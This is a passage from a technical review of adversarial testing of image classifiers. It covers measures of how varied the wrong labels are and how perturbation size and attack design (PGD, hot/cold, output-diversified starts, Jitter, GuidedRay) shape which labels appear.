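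A model can be too robust without losing accuracy on normal test images, because the dataset contains no images that would reveal the problem. MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost pure black and white, so a model can rely on crude cues. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 and survives changes of 0.4, but it is hardly what makes a digit an 8. Tramèr and colleagues tried to discourage such shortcuts by adding small rotations and shifts to the training images. The resulting models agreed with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still agreed with them less often than an undefended model did.

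Tramèr and colleagues ran their experiments only on MNIST because no other image task had models robust enough to show the effect. For photographs, they give examples instead. In one ImageNet picture, an L2 change of 19 was enough to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size was invisible. They also cite work in which a pattern of 16/255 made a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and other work in which changes of 32/255 turned CIFAR-10 images of one class into another. By 2020, two teams were already trying to make CIFAR-10 models robust at 32/255. A model that fully achieved this would have to label some pictures as objects that people can no longer see in them.

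## Measuring the diversity of wrong labels

Suppose two test suites each contain 100 valid images that a model mislabels. The model labels every image in one suite a frog, but gives ten different wrong labels in the other. The attack success rate is 100% for both, so a tester who wants varied failures needs another measure. Testers use the number of distinct wrong labels, the number of distinct pairs of true and wrong labels, and how evenly the images are spread across the wrong labels.

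### Counting labels and pairs

A count of distinct wrong labels is easy to compute but soon reaches its maximum when there are few classes. *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* (2021), which introduces a test generator called DeepWalk, uses this count to compare several generators. On CIFAR-10, most of them produced errors in all ten labels, so the count could not distinguish between them.

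Counting pairs of true and predicted labels preserves more information. Rahman and Eisty (2025) call each such pair a fault type in *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning*. Reading a 7 as a 1 and reading a 1 as a 7 are therefore different fault types. Ten classes allow 10 × 9 = 90 types. ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow 999,000, so any practical test suite can reveal only a small fraction of them.

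Some of these pairs may never occur with a given model and attack. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) therefore divides a suite's count by the number of pairs that occur in the pool of candidate images. If the pool yields 60 pairs and the suite reveals 45 of them, the rate is 75%, although the suite covers only half of the 90 possible pairs. The rate works for comparing suites drawn from the same pool, but rates from two values of ε are harder to compare because each value produces a different pool and therefore its own denominator.

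### Evenness

Counts ignore how often each label occurs. A suite with 91 predictions of "frog" and one of each of the other nine labels has the maximum of ten labels, although nearly all its predictions are the same. Harel-Canada and colleagues therefore borrowed Pielou's evenness from ecology, where it describes how evenly a community divides among its species:

J = −Σ p log p / log C

Here p is each label's share of the predictions and C is the number of classes. The numerator is the Shannon entropy, which is 0 when all predictions fall on one label and log C when they divide equally among all C labels. Labels that never occur add nothing. Four suites of 100 images with ten classes give:

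| Predictions | Distinct labels | J |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for each label | 10 | 1 |
| 45, 45 and 10 | 3 | 0.41 |
| 91, and 1 for each other label | 10 | 0.22 |
| 100 for one label | 1 | 0 |

For the 45/45/10 split, the entropy in natural logarithms is 0.359 + 0.359 + 0.230 = 0.949, and dividing by log C = log 10 = 2.303 gives 0.41. Ecologists often divide instead by the logarithm of the number of species present, here log 3, which would give 0.86. Dividing by log C lowers the score for missing labels as well as for unequal shares.

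Published evenness scores need checking because some do not match their stated formulas. *Provably Valid and Diverse Mutations of Real-World Media Data for DNN Testing* prints a formula that divides by C instead of log C. With ten classes and natural logarithms, that formula gives at most 0.23, so the paper's CIFAR-10 scores close to 1 must come from dividing by log C. Harel-Canada and colleagues report an evenness of 0.26 for an MNIST suite in which 45% of the predictions were 8s. If 8 was the most common label, evenness must be between 0.41 and 0.82, depending on how the other predictions were distributed, so their formula cannot give 0.26.

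### Why evenness should cover failures only

Harel-Canada and colleagues compute J over all of a suite's predictions, including the correct ones. Their suites start with ten correctly classified images per class, so J is 1 before the attack begins and stays 1 if every attack fails.

A weak attack that always produces the same wrong label also scores well. Suppose the attack makes the model label two images from each of the other nine classes as 8 and fails on the rest. The model then predicts "8" 28 times and every other label eight times, which gives J = 0.94. Over the 18 misclassified images alone, J is 0.

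When all the seeds belong to one class, including correct predictions distorts the score in the opposite direction. If every attack fails, all the predictions fall on the true label and J is 0, and the score rises as attacks start to succeed. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) reports the entropy for each MNIST digit under FGSM, with a maximum of 3.27 bits. Nine wrong labels can give at most 3.17 bits, which happens when they are equally common, so the calculation must include correct predictions. If such a score rises with ε, part of the increase may reflect a higher success rate.

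Testers should therefore compute evenness on failures alone, as the DeepWalk paper does. For seeds from a single class, the maximum entropy is log(C − 1), because C − 1 of the C labels are wrong. *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) similarly assumes that, without other information, each wrong label has a probability of 1/(C − 1).

Even when computed only on failures, J does not depend on which images received which label. If a model labels every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on up to every 9 as a 0, all ten wrong labels are equally common and J is 1. Yet the suite contains only 10 of the 90 possible pairs of true and wrong labels, and the wrong label can be predicted from the true digit.

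One remedy is to compute the entropy separately for each true class and average the results, which gives 0 in this example. *On Discriminative vs. Generative classifiers* (2026), a study of models that recognise actions in video, uses such an average. It treats a high score as a weakness, because a model that makes scattered errors may split one action into several. A high score can therefore indicate a problem with a model even though it is desirable for a test suite. Since a model that makes many kinds of error will raise the diversity of almost any suite, testers should compare suites on the same model.

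A high score can also come from the test's design. A targeted attack that aims equally often at every label, and always succeeds, produces a J of 1 whatever the model's tendencies. Invalid images can raise the score too, since a model may give them varied labels that aren't evidence of any fault.

### Suite size and related labels

The number of distinct labels or pairs grows with the number of failures. If all 90 pairs were equally likely, the expected number of distinct pairs among n failures would be 90 × (1 − (89/90)ⁿ):

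| Failures | Expected distinct pairs |
|---|---|
| 50 | 39 |
| 100 | 61 |
| 500 | 90 |

Suites must therefore be equal in size, which should be measured by the number of failures. If an attack succeeds on 50 of 100 images at one ε and on all 100 at a larger ε, the larger ε will probably produce more pairs even if the pattern of errors has not changed. A tester can correct for this by repeatedly drawing 50 failures at random from the larger set and averaging the pair counts.

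Evenness also depends on the size of the suite. A suite of 100 failures can contain at most 100 different labels, so J cannot exceed log 100 / log 1,000, or 0.67, on ImageNet. A score of 0.6 from that suite is close to the maximum on ImageNet, while the same score on CIFAR-10 shows a strong preference for some labels.

None of these measures accounts for what the labels mean. Mistaking one breed of dog for another counts as much as mistaking a dog for a lorry. If 100 failures were split equally among ten of ImageNet's more than 100 dog breeds, J would be 0.33, the same as for ten unrelated objects.

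A class hierarchy can distinguish the two cases. ImageNet takes its labels from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a tree, so a tester can merge all the breeds into "dog" before computing the score. J then falls to 0 for the suite of dog breeds and hardly changes for the unrelated objects. The result depends on how far up the tree the tester merges labels, so it makes sense to report both the merged and original scores.

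### Diverse images and diverse labels

In software testing research, "diversity" often refers to the test images rather than the labels. Measures of input diversity compare the images with one another and usually don't require predictions from the model under test.

The simplest of these measures use distances. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) measures the spread of samples around their mean, the distance from each sample to its nearest neighbours, and the length of the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the samples. These measures can give different results. For example, two tight groups of images far apart have a large spread around the mean but small distances between neighbours.

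Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, compare images by their features. They pass every image through VGG-16, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1. If V is a matrix with one row of features per image, the geometric diversity of the set is

G = det(V Vᵀ)

G is the squared volume of the usually slanted box whose edges are the images' feature vectors. For two vectors of length 1, G is sin²θ, where θ is the angle between them. It is 1 at a right angle, 0.75 at 60°, 0.03 at 10° and 0 if the vectors are identical. A single duplicate reduces a whole set's score to 0, and the score is also 0 whenever there are more images than features. For large sets the determinant can be too large for a computer to store, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues use its logarithm.

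In tests on sets of 100 unaltered images, geometric diversity rose at every step as the number of classes in a set increased from one to ten. A measure based on standard deviation rose less regularly. Another, based on how well the images' features compress together, hardly changed and took about an hour per set. Adversarial perturbations can disturb the features of networks like VGG-16, as the attacks on LPIPS showed, so geometric diversity may be less reliable for attacked images.

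The visual diversity of adversarial images does not determine the diversity of their wrong labels. *NAG* (2017) trains a generator that produces many perturbations, and shows one photograph with four of them added. GoogLeNet gave the four nearly identical images four different wrong labels. Conversely, a classifier could label photographs of ten different kinds of object all as "frog".

The spread of perturbation sizes doesn't show how diverse the wrong labels are. FGSM perturbations usually all have the same L∞ size, but the resulting images can receive varied labels or all the same one. Perturbations from a minimum-norm attack differ widely in size, yet the images could all receive the same label.

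### Whether diversity is a good goal

The main argument for seeking diversity is that similar failures may share one cause. Aghababaeyan and colleagues argue that a high failure count is misleading if most of the failures come from the same fault, and that a test suite that produces such failures wastes computing time and labelling effort.

They estimate the number of faults by clustering misclassified images according to their features and their true and predicted labels. For one CIFAR-10 network, 2,880 misclassified images formed 187 clusters. To test whether a cluster corresponds to a fault, they took each of the ten largest clusters in turn, added 85% of its images to the training data and retrained the network. On average, the retrained network correctly classified 67% of the remaining images in the same cluster but only 28% of those in other clusters. Images in a cluster therefore seem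 to share a cause, although the causes overlap.

Counting label pairs can also miss differences between faults. There are only 90 pairs for the 187 clusters, so at least one pair must occur in three or more clusters. A model may have several different reasons for mistaking cats for dogs, but these are counted as one fault.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing*, reject diversity as a guide for finding errors. Ordinary software can fail in many ways in many places, they argue, so it makes sense to exercise as much of it as possible. An image classifier performs a few simple mathematical operations, and the tester is looking for one specific event, a wrong label. Tests should therefore aim directly at that event. One of their directed metrics is the margin

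max over j ≠ i of ( fⱼ(x′) − fᵢ(x′) )

where i is the correct label and fⱼ(x′) is the model's raw score for label j. The margin becomes positive when a wrong label overtakes the correct one. For small perturbations they estimate it from the gradient, much as FGSM and PGD do with the loss.

Wang and colleagues compared these gradient-based metrics with neuron coverage and other diversity measures, such as how far an altered image's activations differ from the seed's. They used each metric to choose the most promising alteration of every seed, and repeated the process for up to five rounds. With small perturbations, the gradient-based metrics were close to ten times as effective as the diversity metrics after the third round. On CIFAR-100, the L∞ limit was 0.006 per round, or about 0.03 in total.

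Part of that advantage comes from the search method. The gradient-based metrics could calculate a good perturbation directly, while the others had to choose from 140 random ones. The directed metrics that also chose from random perturbations still did better than the diversity metrics. This comparison is fairer evidence for the paper's argument. For changes such as rotation and blur, the differences mattered less. After three rounds on a CIFAR-100 model, accuracy was 0.05% with the margin and 0.92% with the activation-based diversity metric, so both had found an error for almost every seed.

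The experiment measured how many seeds the model misclassified, not how many different wrong labels or faults the tests revealed. It is good evidence against using diversity of activations to find failures, but it does not show whether a varied set of failures is more useful than a repetitive one. Wang and colleagues accept that diversity matters in fairness tests, since tests drawn from one group of people would hide poor performance on another.

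Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, counted failures and clusters of failures for 15 ways of choosing test inputs. Across 30 settings, selection by geometric diversity found an average of 3.95 clusters, compared with 4.01 for random selection. Aghababaeyan and colleagues had found a modest positive correlation (0.25 to 0.39) between geometric diversity and the number of faults on three datasets. Geometric diversity does not help selection, probably because a varied set of images can consist mostly of images that the model classifies correctly.

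Maximising failures has its own cost. Zhang and colleagues also selected an average of 125 images from a mixture of ordinary and adversarial MNIST digits:

| Selection method | Failures | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Images least like the training data (DSA) | 125 | 6.75 |
| Images the model is least certain about (DeepGini) | 118.25 | 16.5 |
| Geometric diversity | 62.5 | 11.75 |
| Random choice | 61.25 | 11.25 |

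Every image that DSA selected was a failure, but those failures fell into fewer clusters than the ones random selection found. DeepGini found nearly as many failures as DSA and more than twice as many clusters, so a method that targets failures can still find varied ones.

Rahman and Eisty found a similar split between the number of failures and the variety of fault types. In one test on FGSM images, a method that favours unusual images found few failures but scored 0.95 for variety, while their own method found many and scored 0.39. Some of their variety scores exceed 1, which should be impossible for a share of a theoretical maximum, so the exact figures deserve caution.

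*DeepGD* (2023) takes a middle position by selecting images for both geometric diversity and the model's uncertainty. For adversarial tests, it seems better to find failures with a directed attack and then measure the diversity of their labels. A tester can then choose a varied subset of the failures without making the attack less effective.

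## How perturbation size affects which wrong labels appear

A larger perturbation budget makes more wrong labels possible, but an attack may not return a wider range of them. Suppose a small change to a photograph of a cat can make a model label it "dog", but only a larger change can make the model label it "frog". An attack that stops at the first error may still return "dog" when the budget allows the larger change.

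A wrong label is reachable from a seed at budget ε if the model gives that label to at least one image within ε of the seed. The observed labels are the ones an attack returns, so they depend on how the attack searches as well as on the model, the seed and the budget.

### Reachable labels

For a linear classifier, a short calculation shows when a wrong label can overtake the true one. The classifier gives each label k the score wₖ·x + bₖ, where wₖ is a list of weights and bₖ is a constant. Let y be the true label and gⱼ the gap between its score and that of a wrong label j. A perturbation δ raises j's score relative to y's by (wⱼ − wᵧ)·δ. Under an L∞ budget, the largest possible rise, which comes from an FGSM-style step, is ε times the L1 norm of the weight difference, the sum of its absolute values. Label j can therefore catch up with the true label only if

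ε · ‖wⱼ − wᵧ‖₁ ≥ gⱼ

At equality the two labels tie, and above it j can overtake. Dividing the gap by the L1 norm gives the threshold for each label:

| Wrong label | Score gap | L1 norm | Threshold | Can overtake at 4/255 | At 8/255 | At 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 100 | 5.1/255 | no | yes | yes |
| B | 3 | 100 | 7.65/255 | no | yes | yes |
| C | 6 | 120 | 12.75/255 | no | no | yes |

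No wrong label can overtake the correct one at a perturbation budget of 4/255, but two can at 8/255 and three can at 16/255. The calculation ignores the limits on pixel values. If many pixels are already black or white, some of the required changes are impossible, and the wrong labels need larger budgets than calculated.

The label with the second-highest score is not always the first that can overtake the true label as the budget grows. If B's L1 norm were 200, its threshold would be 3.8/255, which is lower than A's, even though A has a higher score than B on the seed.

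To be the model's answer, a label must also score higher than all the other wrong labels. Suppose a fourth label, D, always scores the average of A's and B's scores, minus 1. If A scores 10, B scores 4 and the true label scores 5, then D scores 6, which is higher than the true label but lower than A. No perturbation, however large, can make D the answer, because the average of two numbers never exceeds the larger one. For a linear classifier, a tester can check whether a label can ever be the answer by using linear programming, a standard method for deciding whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution.

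For any classifier, the set of reachable labels never shrinks as ε grows. For example, every image within 4/255 of a seed is also within 8/255 of it, so the larger budget keeps every label the smaller one could reach. Neural networks have no simple test for whether a label is reachable. A successful targeted attack proves that it is, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that it isn't.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how large a perturbation each target label required. In one of their datasets, which contains photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, they took images from the other classes and searched for the smallest perturbation that produced each target label. Success rates rose with perturbation size for all 15 targets, but some targets needed much larger perturbations than others. They also tested every pair of original and target labels and found none that was practically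 impossible. But their search had no effective limit on perturbation size, so this does not mean that every label is reachable at a standard budget.

These measurements can also be used to estimate how many wrong labels an attack can reach from a typical seed. If the classes are equally common, the estimate is the average targeted success rate multiplied by the number of wrong labels. With 15 classes and an average success rate of 90%, the attack can reach about 0.9 × 14, or 12.6, wrong labels per seed. Targeted minimum-norm attacks are convenient because one run per target gives the estimate for every ε.

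Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove a limit on the extra cost of choosing the label. Let γ be a mean squared error that is enough for an untargeted attack, n the number of pixel values, and V₀ a lower bound on the share of all possible images that the classifier assigns to each label. Under the theorem's assumptions, any chosen label then needs a mean squared error of at most

γ · (1 + 2√(ln(1/V₀) / (πnγ)))²

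With V₀ = 5% and γ = 0.00001, the theorem limits the L2 size of a targeted attack to at most 6.6 times that of an untargeted one for 64×64 colour images, and 1.9 times for 400×400 ones. The theorem assumes that each class's images are spread fairly smoothly over the space of possible images. It does not strictly apply to real classes, which the paper's measurements show occupy tiny parts of that space. But in the paper's experiments, the difference in mean squared error between targeted and untargeted attacks shrank as resolution increased.

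At a fixed budget, some labels can be much harder to reach than others. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses CLIP to make targeted perturbations and tests them on other classifiers. For CIFAR-100, the average success rate over seven classifiers was 93.6% for "bicycle" and 40.5% for "road", which ranged from 14.6% on a ResNet to 93.1% on a vision transformer. The paper's explanation is that classifiers recognise some labels by colours or other coarse features, which a perturbation cannot easily imitate. The low ResNet figure may partly reflect the method, since an attack with direct access to the ResNet might well reach "road" more often.

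### Observed labels

An untargeted attack that stops at the first error returns one label per seed. Suppose it starts at the seed and takes steps of 1/255. It follows the same path for at least the first eight steps whether the budget is 8/255 or 16/255. If the model misclassifies the image as "dog" after the fifth step, both runs return the same image and label. The larger budget can therefore add labels to the test suite only through seeds on which the smaller budget failed.

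If an attack's step size depends on the perturbation budget ε, the attack follows a different path under a larger budget and may end at a different label. APGD, for example, takes a first step of 2ε.

An attack that continues after the first error tends to strengthen the label it has already found. If zₖ is the logit for label k and pₖ is its probability, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

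∇J = Σ pₖ · ∇(zₖ − zᵧ), summed over the wrong labels k

Each wrong label influences the attack's direction in proportion to its current probability. If "dog" has a probability of 8% and "frog" has 2%, the term for "dog" has four times the weight. Once "dog" reaches 95%, the other labels have almost no influence, even if a larger perturbation budget has made them reachable.

Over longer distances, the attack may instead move towards a few labels that are easy to reach from many seeds. In the linear example, the largest lead that label j can gain over the true label is ε · ‖wⱼ − wᵧ‖₁ − gⱼ. An attack that maximises this lead would compare:

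| Budget | Largest lead for A | For B | For C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 1.1 | 0.1 | none |
| 16/255 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 64/255 | 23.1 | 22.1 | 24.1 |

The attack produces label A at budgets below 51/255 and label C above that. It never produces B, although B can overtake the true label once the budget reaches 7.65/255. If C's L1 norm were 200 instead of 120, the switch from A to C would come at 10.2/255, close to the budgets that testers use.

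The score gaps vary from seed to seed, but the L1 norms are the same for every seed with a given true label. At small budgets, the gaps mostly determine which wrong label appears, so different photographs of cats can receive different wrong labels. At very large budgets, the norms dominate, and every photograph of a cat receives the same wrong label. As the budget grows, the observed labels can therefore become less diverse even though more labels are reachable. Networks are not linear, so experiments are needed to determine whether this happens at ordinary budgets.

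### Labels that were already close

Two 2021 studies of ImageNet classifiers compared the wrong labels with the model's ranking of labels for the unaltered image.

Jung, Akhtar and Hassan (2021), in *Analysing Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning*, ran 16 untargeted attacks on 1,000 images and four classifiers, which gave 64,000 altered images. Some attacks had a fixed budget (8/255 for the L∞ versions), while others searched for the smallest change. The outcomes were:

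| Rank of the new label on the unaltered image | Share of altered images |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 52.2% |
| 3rd | 12.2% |
| 4th | 5.8% |
| 5th | 3.4% |
| 6th to 1,000th | 21.6% |
| No error | 4.7% |

In about 77% of successful attacks, the wrong label was one of the four the model had ranked just below the correct one.

The wrong label depended more on the attacked model than on the attack. Many or all of the 16 attacks often produced the same label for a given image and model, while labels varied much more across the four models when the image and attack were fixed. Some images were exceptions, such as a picture of jeans that was labeled "miniskirt" in 63 of 64 cases and "hoopskirt" in the other.

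Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks often produced the same wrong label, which suggests that at these perturbation sizes, going further past the decision boundary usually did not change the label. Jung and colleagues caution that all 16 attacks follow gradients, which may explain why they behave alike. The most dissimilar attacks produced the same label less often, especially on Inception-v3, the most complex of the four networks.

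Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, studied transfer, where an image made to fool one model also fools another. They started with 19,025 images that seven models all classified correctly, and attacked them with PGD at a budget of 38/255 and with the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 20. This gave 289,244 images that fooled a second model. In 71.1% of these cases, the wrong label was among the second model's top five for the unaltered image, and in 59.6% it was among the top three. Since the correct label takes first place, two wrong labels account for nearly 60% of the cases and the next two for only about 12%. (The text also gives a count of 215,717 for the top five, which would be 75%.)

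Many of these errors were between closely related classes:

| Original image | Labels in the group | Wrong label from the same group | Expected if wrong labels were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog family | 130 | 84.6% | 13% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 6% |
| Cat family | 13 | 51.3% | 1% |
| Spider and relatives | 9 | 52.3% | 1% |

The last column assumes all 999 wrong labels are equally likely. Ozbulak and colleagues argue that mistaking one brown dog breed for another is plausible and should perhaps not count as a successful attack.

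The study's PGD budget of 38/255 was almost five times the common 8/255, yet in most errors the wrong label was still one that the second model had already ranked highly. But the budget was only an upper limit. The attack stopped when an image became adversarial, so many changes may have been far smaller. The study therefore shows that a high limit does not guarantee varied labels, but it cannot show what changes of 38/255 would do. Selecting images that fooled a second model may also have favoured confusions that different models share.

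Adversarially trained models show a similar concentration. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Schwinn, Raab and colleagues attacked 19 such models on CIFAR-10 with APGD at 8/255. They averaged the models' confusion matrices, which record how often each true label turns into each wrong one. A few pairs of labels accounted for most of the errors. Some pairs were related objects, such as cats and dogs or cars and trucks, and others often have similar backgrounds, such as planes and ships or deer and frogs.

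### Dominant labels

Some attacks produce the same few labels for most seeds. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a model when added to almost any image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) links each ImageNet class to the wrong label that most of its altered images receive. Images from many classes received one of several "dominant labels", although the method did not target any particular label. The paper hypothesizes that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images.

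*FG-UAP* (2022), which introduces another universal attack, found that a very high share of predictions fell on the k most common labels for every model it tested. Each model's most common label was also the one it gave to the perturbation alone.

We would expect this from the linear classifier. A fixed perturbation δ adds wⱼ·δ to the score of label j for every seed. As δ grows, this shared contribution outweighs the differences between seeds, so the same label scores highest for nearly all of them. The model is then, in effect, classifying the perturbation. PGD makes a different perturbation for each seed, so its labels need not converge.

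The theorem by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues requires every label to occupy a reasonable share of the image space. If a few dominant labels take up most of the space, some of the others could have only a tiny share, and the theorem's limit on the perturbation size needed to reach them would be much weaker.

### Comparing labels at different strengths

No published study seems to count distinct wrong labels over a range of ε while keeping the seeds, model and attack the same. The nearest result is in *Almost for Free* (Warnecke and Rieck, 2026), which compared the most common labels at two strengths.

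Warnecke and Rieck's attack trains an image filter, a small grid of weights that computes the change to each pixel from the pixel and its neighbours. The same filter produces a different perturbation for each image. Training maximises the model's loss while penalising large filter weights, and a stronger penalty gives a weaker perturbation. The two researchers trained 5×5 filters against a ResNet-50 and compared results at PSNRs of 30 dB and 20 dB, which correspond to root-mean-square pixel changes of about 8/255 and 25.5/255.

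| | Weaker change (30 dB) | Stronger change (20 dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Most common wrong label | window screen, 39.1% | swing, 20.1% |
| Share of the five most common labels | 43.2% | 38.8% |
| Chance that two random failures share a label | 15% to 16% | 5% to 7% |

The last row follows from the published shares. It is a range because Warnecke and Rieck list only the five most common labels. Their text still has the placeholders "X" and "Y" where the numbers of distinct labels should be.

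The labels were more diverse at the greater strength, mainly because no single label was as common as "window screen" was at the lower strength. Warnecke and Rieck suggest that a weaker penalty gives the filter more freedom to use several labels. That is plausible, but they trained a separate filter for each strength, and the two lists of common labels do not overlap. The difference may partly reflect which filter each training run happened to produce. Applying one filter at several strengths would better isolate the effect of strength.

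In one experiment, an ordinary edge-detection filter was subtracted from a photograph with increasing strength, and a VGG-13 classifier's predicted label changed several times. The label for a seed may therefore differ from one strength to the next, even when the direction of the perturbation stays much the same.

None of this shows how label diversity depends on ε for PGD or other common attacks. In the linear example, diversity can rise or fall as ε grows, and the filter result is one comparison on one network. Finding out for a particular model requires measuring diversity on that model, with equal numbers of failures at each ε.

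### Aiming at each label in turn

Testers can often get more wrong labels without raising ε. The simplest way is to run a targeted attack for each wrong label and keep every success. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes MT-PGD, a version of PGD that does this. The computation it needs grows with the number of labels.

Testers can save time by targeting only the highest-scoring labels, as AutoAttack does with nine, but this leaves lower-ranked labels untested. A report should therefore state both how many labels the tester targeted and how many the attack reached.

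The hot/cold method is an early and cheaper way to aim at several labels. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, call the target label "hot" and the current label "cold". For each target, they build a list with one number per label:

- for the hot label, the absolute value of its logit;
- for the cold label, minus its logit;
- for every other label, zero.

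If the current label has a logit of 12 and the target has 5, the list has −12 in the current label's place, 5 in the target's place and zeros elsewhere. The method passes this list backwards through the network to find which pixel changes would lower the current label's score and raise the target's. It then moves the image in that direction until the label changes, and uses a binary search to find the smallest change that works. Each target gives a new direction, so an MNIST image has up to nine. Rozsa and colleagues used 20 on ImageNet.

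Different labels sometimes required changes of almost the same size. In one MNIST example, a 9 became a 4 with an L∞ change of 22/255 and a 2 with a change of 24/255. With a goldfish photograph and ResNet-152, aiming at the most similar class gave "bee" at 14/255, while aiming at the 13th most similar gave "cock" at 7/255. As in the linear example, a lower-ranked label can be nearer to the seed. These are single examples, and a straight-line search can miss labels that PGD would reach by changing direction. The network may also assign a third label before it assigns the target, so testers should record the label they obtain.

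### Starting from varied outputs

Running PGD from several random starting points is a less direct way to seek different labels. Random starts differ in their pixels, but the model's outputs for them may be nearly identical. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, therefore propose output-diversified initialization, which chooses starting points with different outputs. If f(x) is the list of logits, the procedure is:

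1. Draw a list w with one random number between −1 and 1 for each label.
2. Take two signed gradient steps that increase w·f(x), and project the image back into the ε-ball after each step.
3. Start PGD from the resulting image, and draw a new w for the next run.

A large positive entry in w pushes the image towards the corresponding label, and a negative entry pushes it away. The perturbation budget stays the same throughout.

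On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, the outputs for two starting points were on average 6.41 apart with this method and 0.38 apart with random starts. With 20 starts per image and the same total number of steps, the model's accuracy under PGD was 46.06% with random starts and 44.45% with this method. Accuracy fell from 43.5% to 42.3% on ImageNet and hardly changed on MNIST.

A longer version of the attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 44.00% with 3,000 gradient steps per image, while a published attack that targets each label separately had reached 44.03% with 180,000. The new method therefore takes much less computation to find whether a seed has any error within ε. But Tashiro and colleagues did not count the final labels. PGD can lead very different starting points to the same wrong label, so their results do not show that the method finds more labels.

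*Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* describes a way to vary the outputs without restarts. Its attack, ACG, follows the conjugate gradient, which combines the current gradient with earlier search directions.

### Adding noise to the outputs

Schwinn and colleagues give direct evidence about labels. Their Jitter loss rescales the logits, converts them to probabilities and adds random noise to these at every step. It then measures the distance between the result and a perfect answer, which would be 1 for the true label and 0 for the rest, and the attack increases that distance. If a wrong label has a probability of 0.02 and the noise adds 0.1, the attack treats the probability as 0.12 for that step, and so explores a direction it would otherwise have neglected. The same noise doesn't help with cross-entropy loss, which uses only the probability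 of the true label.

On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, with the same budget of 8/255, Jitter produced considerably more different pairs of true and wrong labels than either APGD's scale-free loss or a version of Jitter without noise. Accuracy under attack was 51.29% with the scale-free loss and 47.85% with Jitter. That is 344 more errors on 10,000 images, or about 7% more, so the extra errors probably explain only a small part of the increase in pairs. The comparison shows only whether each pair occurred, not how often, so the predictions may still have been very uneven.

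Jitter's perturbations were also smaller, with an average L2 size of 0.19 across the 19 models, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the other losses. This is because the attack starts shrinking the perturbation once it finds an error. At least in this case, more varied labels did not require larger perturbations.

### Varying the directions towards one label

*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder case, in which the tester sees only the model's final label, not its scores or gradients. A targeted search then has no obvious place to start, so GuidedRay uses a reference photograph that the model already gives the target label. For each pixel value, it records only whether the reference is higher or lower than the seed. These plus and minus signs define a direction, and the attack changes every pixel value by the same amount along it.

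A single direction of this kind often fails, so GuidedRay makes many by adding noise to the reference image or by rotating, cropping or recolouring it. It tests each direction with one query to the model. When a direction produces the target label, the attack flips blocks of signs to make the perturbation smaller.

In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, Yuan and colleagues compared sets of 200 directions. A direction worked if it produced the target label at any size of change:

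| Set of directions | Average cosine similarity | Directions that worked | Sets with at least one that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least varied | 0.91 | 38% | 73% |
| Intermediate | 0.50 | 39% | 92% |
| Most varied | 0.32 | 40% | 98% |

Individual directions were hardly more likely to work in the varied sets. If each had succeeded independently with a probability of 38%, nearly every set of 200 would have contained at least one success. Only 73% did, which shows that similar directions tend to succeed or fail together, so trying more of them adds little.

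With a perturbation budget of 0.03 (7.65/255) and up to 5,000 queries, GuidedRay reached a randomly chosen target label for 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 69.5% for the best earlier attack in the comparison. Extra reference photographs helped most on ImageNet, where using 30 instead of one raised the success rate from 40.2% to 77.4% at a budget of 0.2 (51/255). GuidedRay succeeded only 5.7% of the time against two CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks, at a budget of 7.65/255.

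GuidedRay varies the route to one label, so the tester has to run it again for every other label, with a reference photograph for each. Trying all nine wrong labels for 100 CIFAR-10 seeds could take up to 4.5 million queries at 5,000 per attempt. If the tester has access to the model's gradients, targeted PGD is a much more efficient way to look for the same labels.

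## Experiments that measure failures, realism and diversity together

Three studies measured how often altered images fool a model, how realistic the images are and how varied the results are. Harel-Canada and colleagues generated about two thousand test suites to test whether activating more of a network's neurons makes a suite better. Mzoughi and colleagues compared four test generators. Duan and colleagues introduced BayesWarp, a generator that changes only part of each image. None of the studies varied the perturbation budget while keeping everything else the same, so their evidence about perturbation size is indirect.

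### Raising neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a test suite activates, and compared it with code coverage. Ten test inputs executed all the code of every network in the comparison but activated fewer than 34% of the neurons. Code coverage is therefore almost useless for judging a neural network's test suite. Neuron coverage does vary with the inputs, but this does not show that a suite with higher coverage is better.

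Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this with 2,095 suites of 100 images each, with every class equally common at the start. They used four networks for MNIST, two for CIFAR-10 and two that predict a steering angle from road images. For the steering networks, they divided the angles into 25 intervals and treated each as a label.

They made the images with PGD, at L∞ budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and with the L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack. To both attacks they added a term that encourages neurons to activate. With this term, the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises

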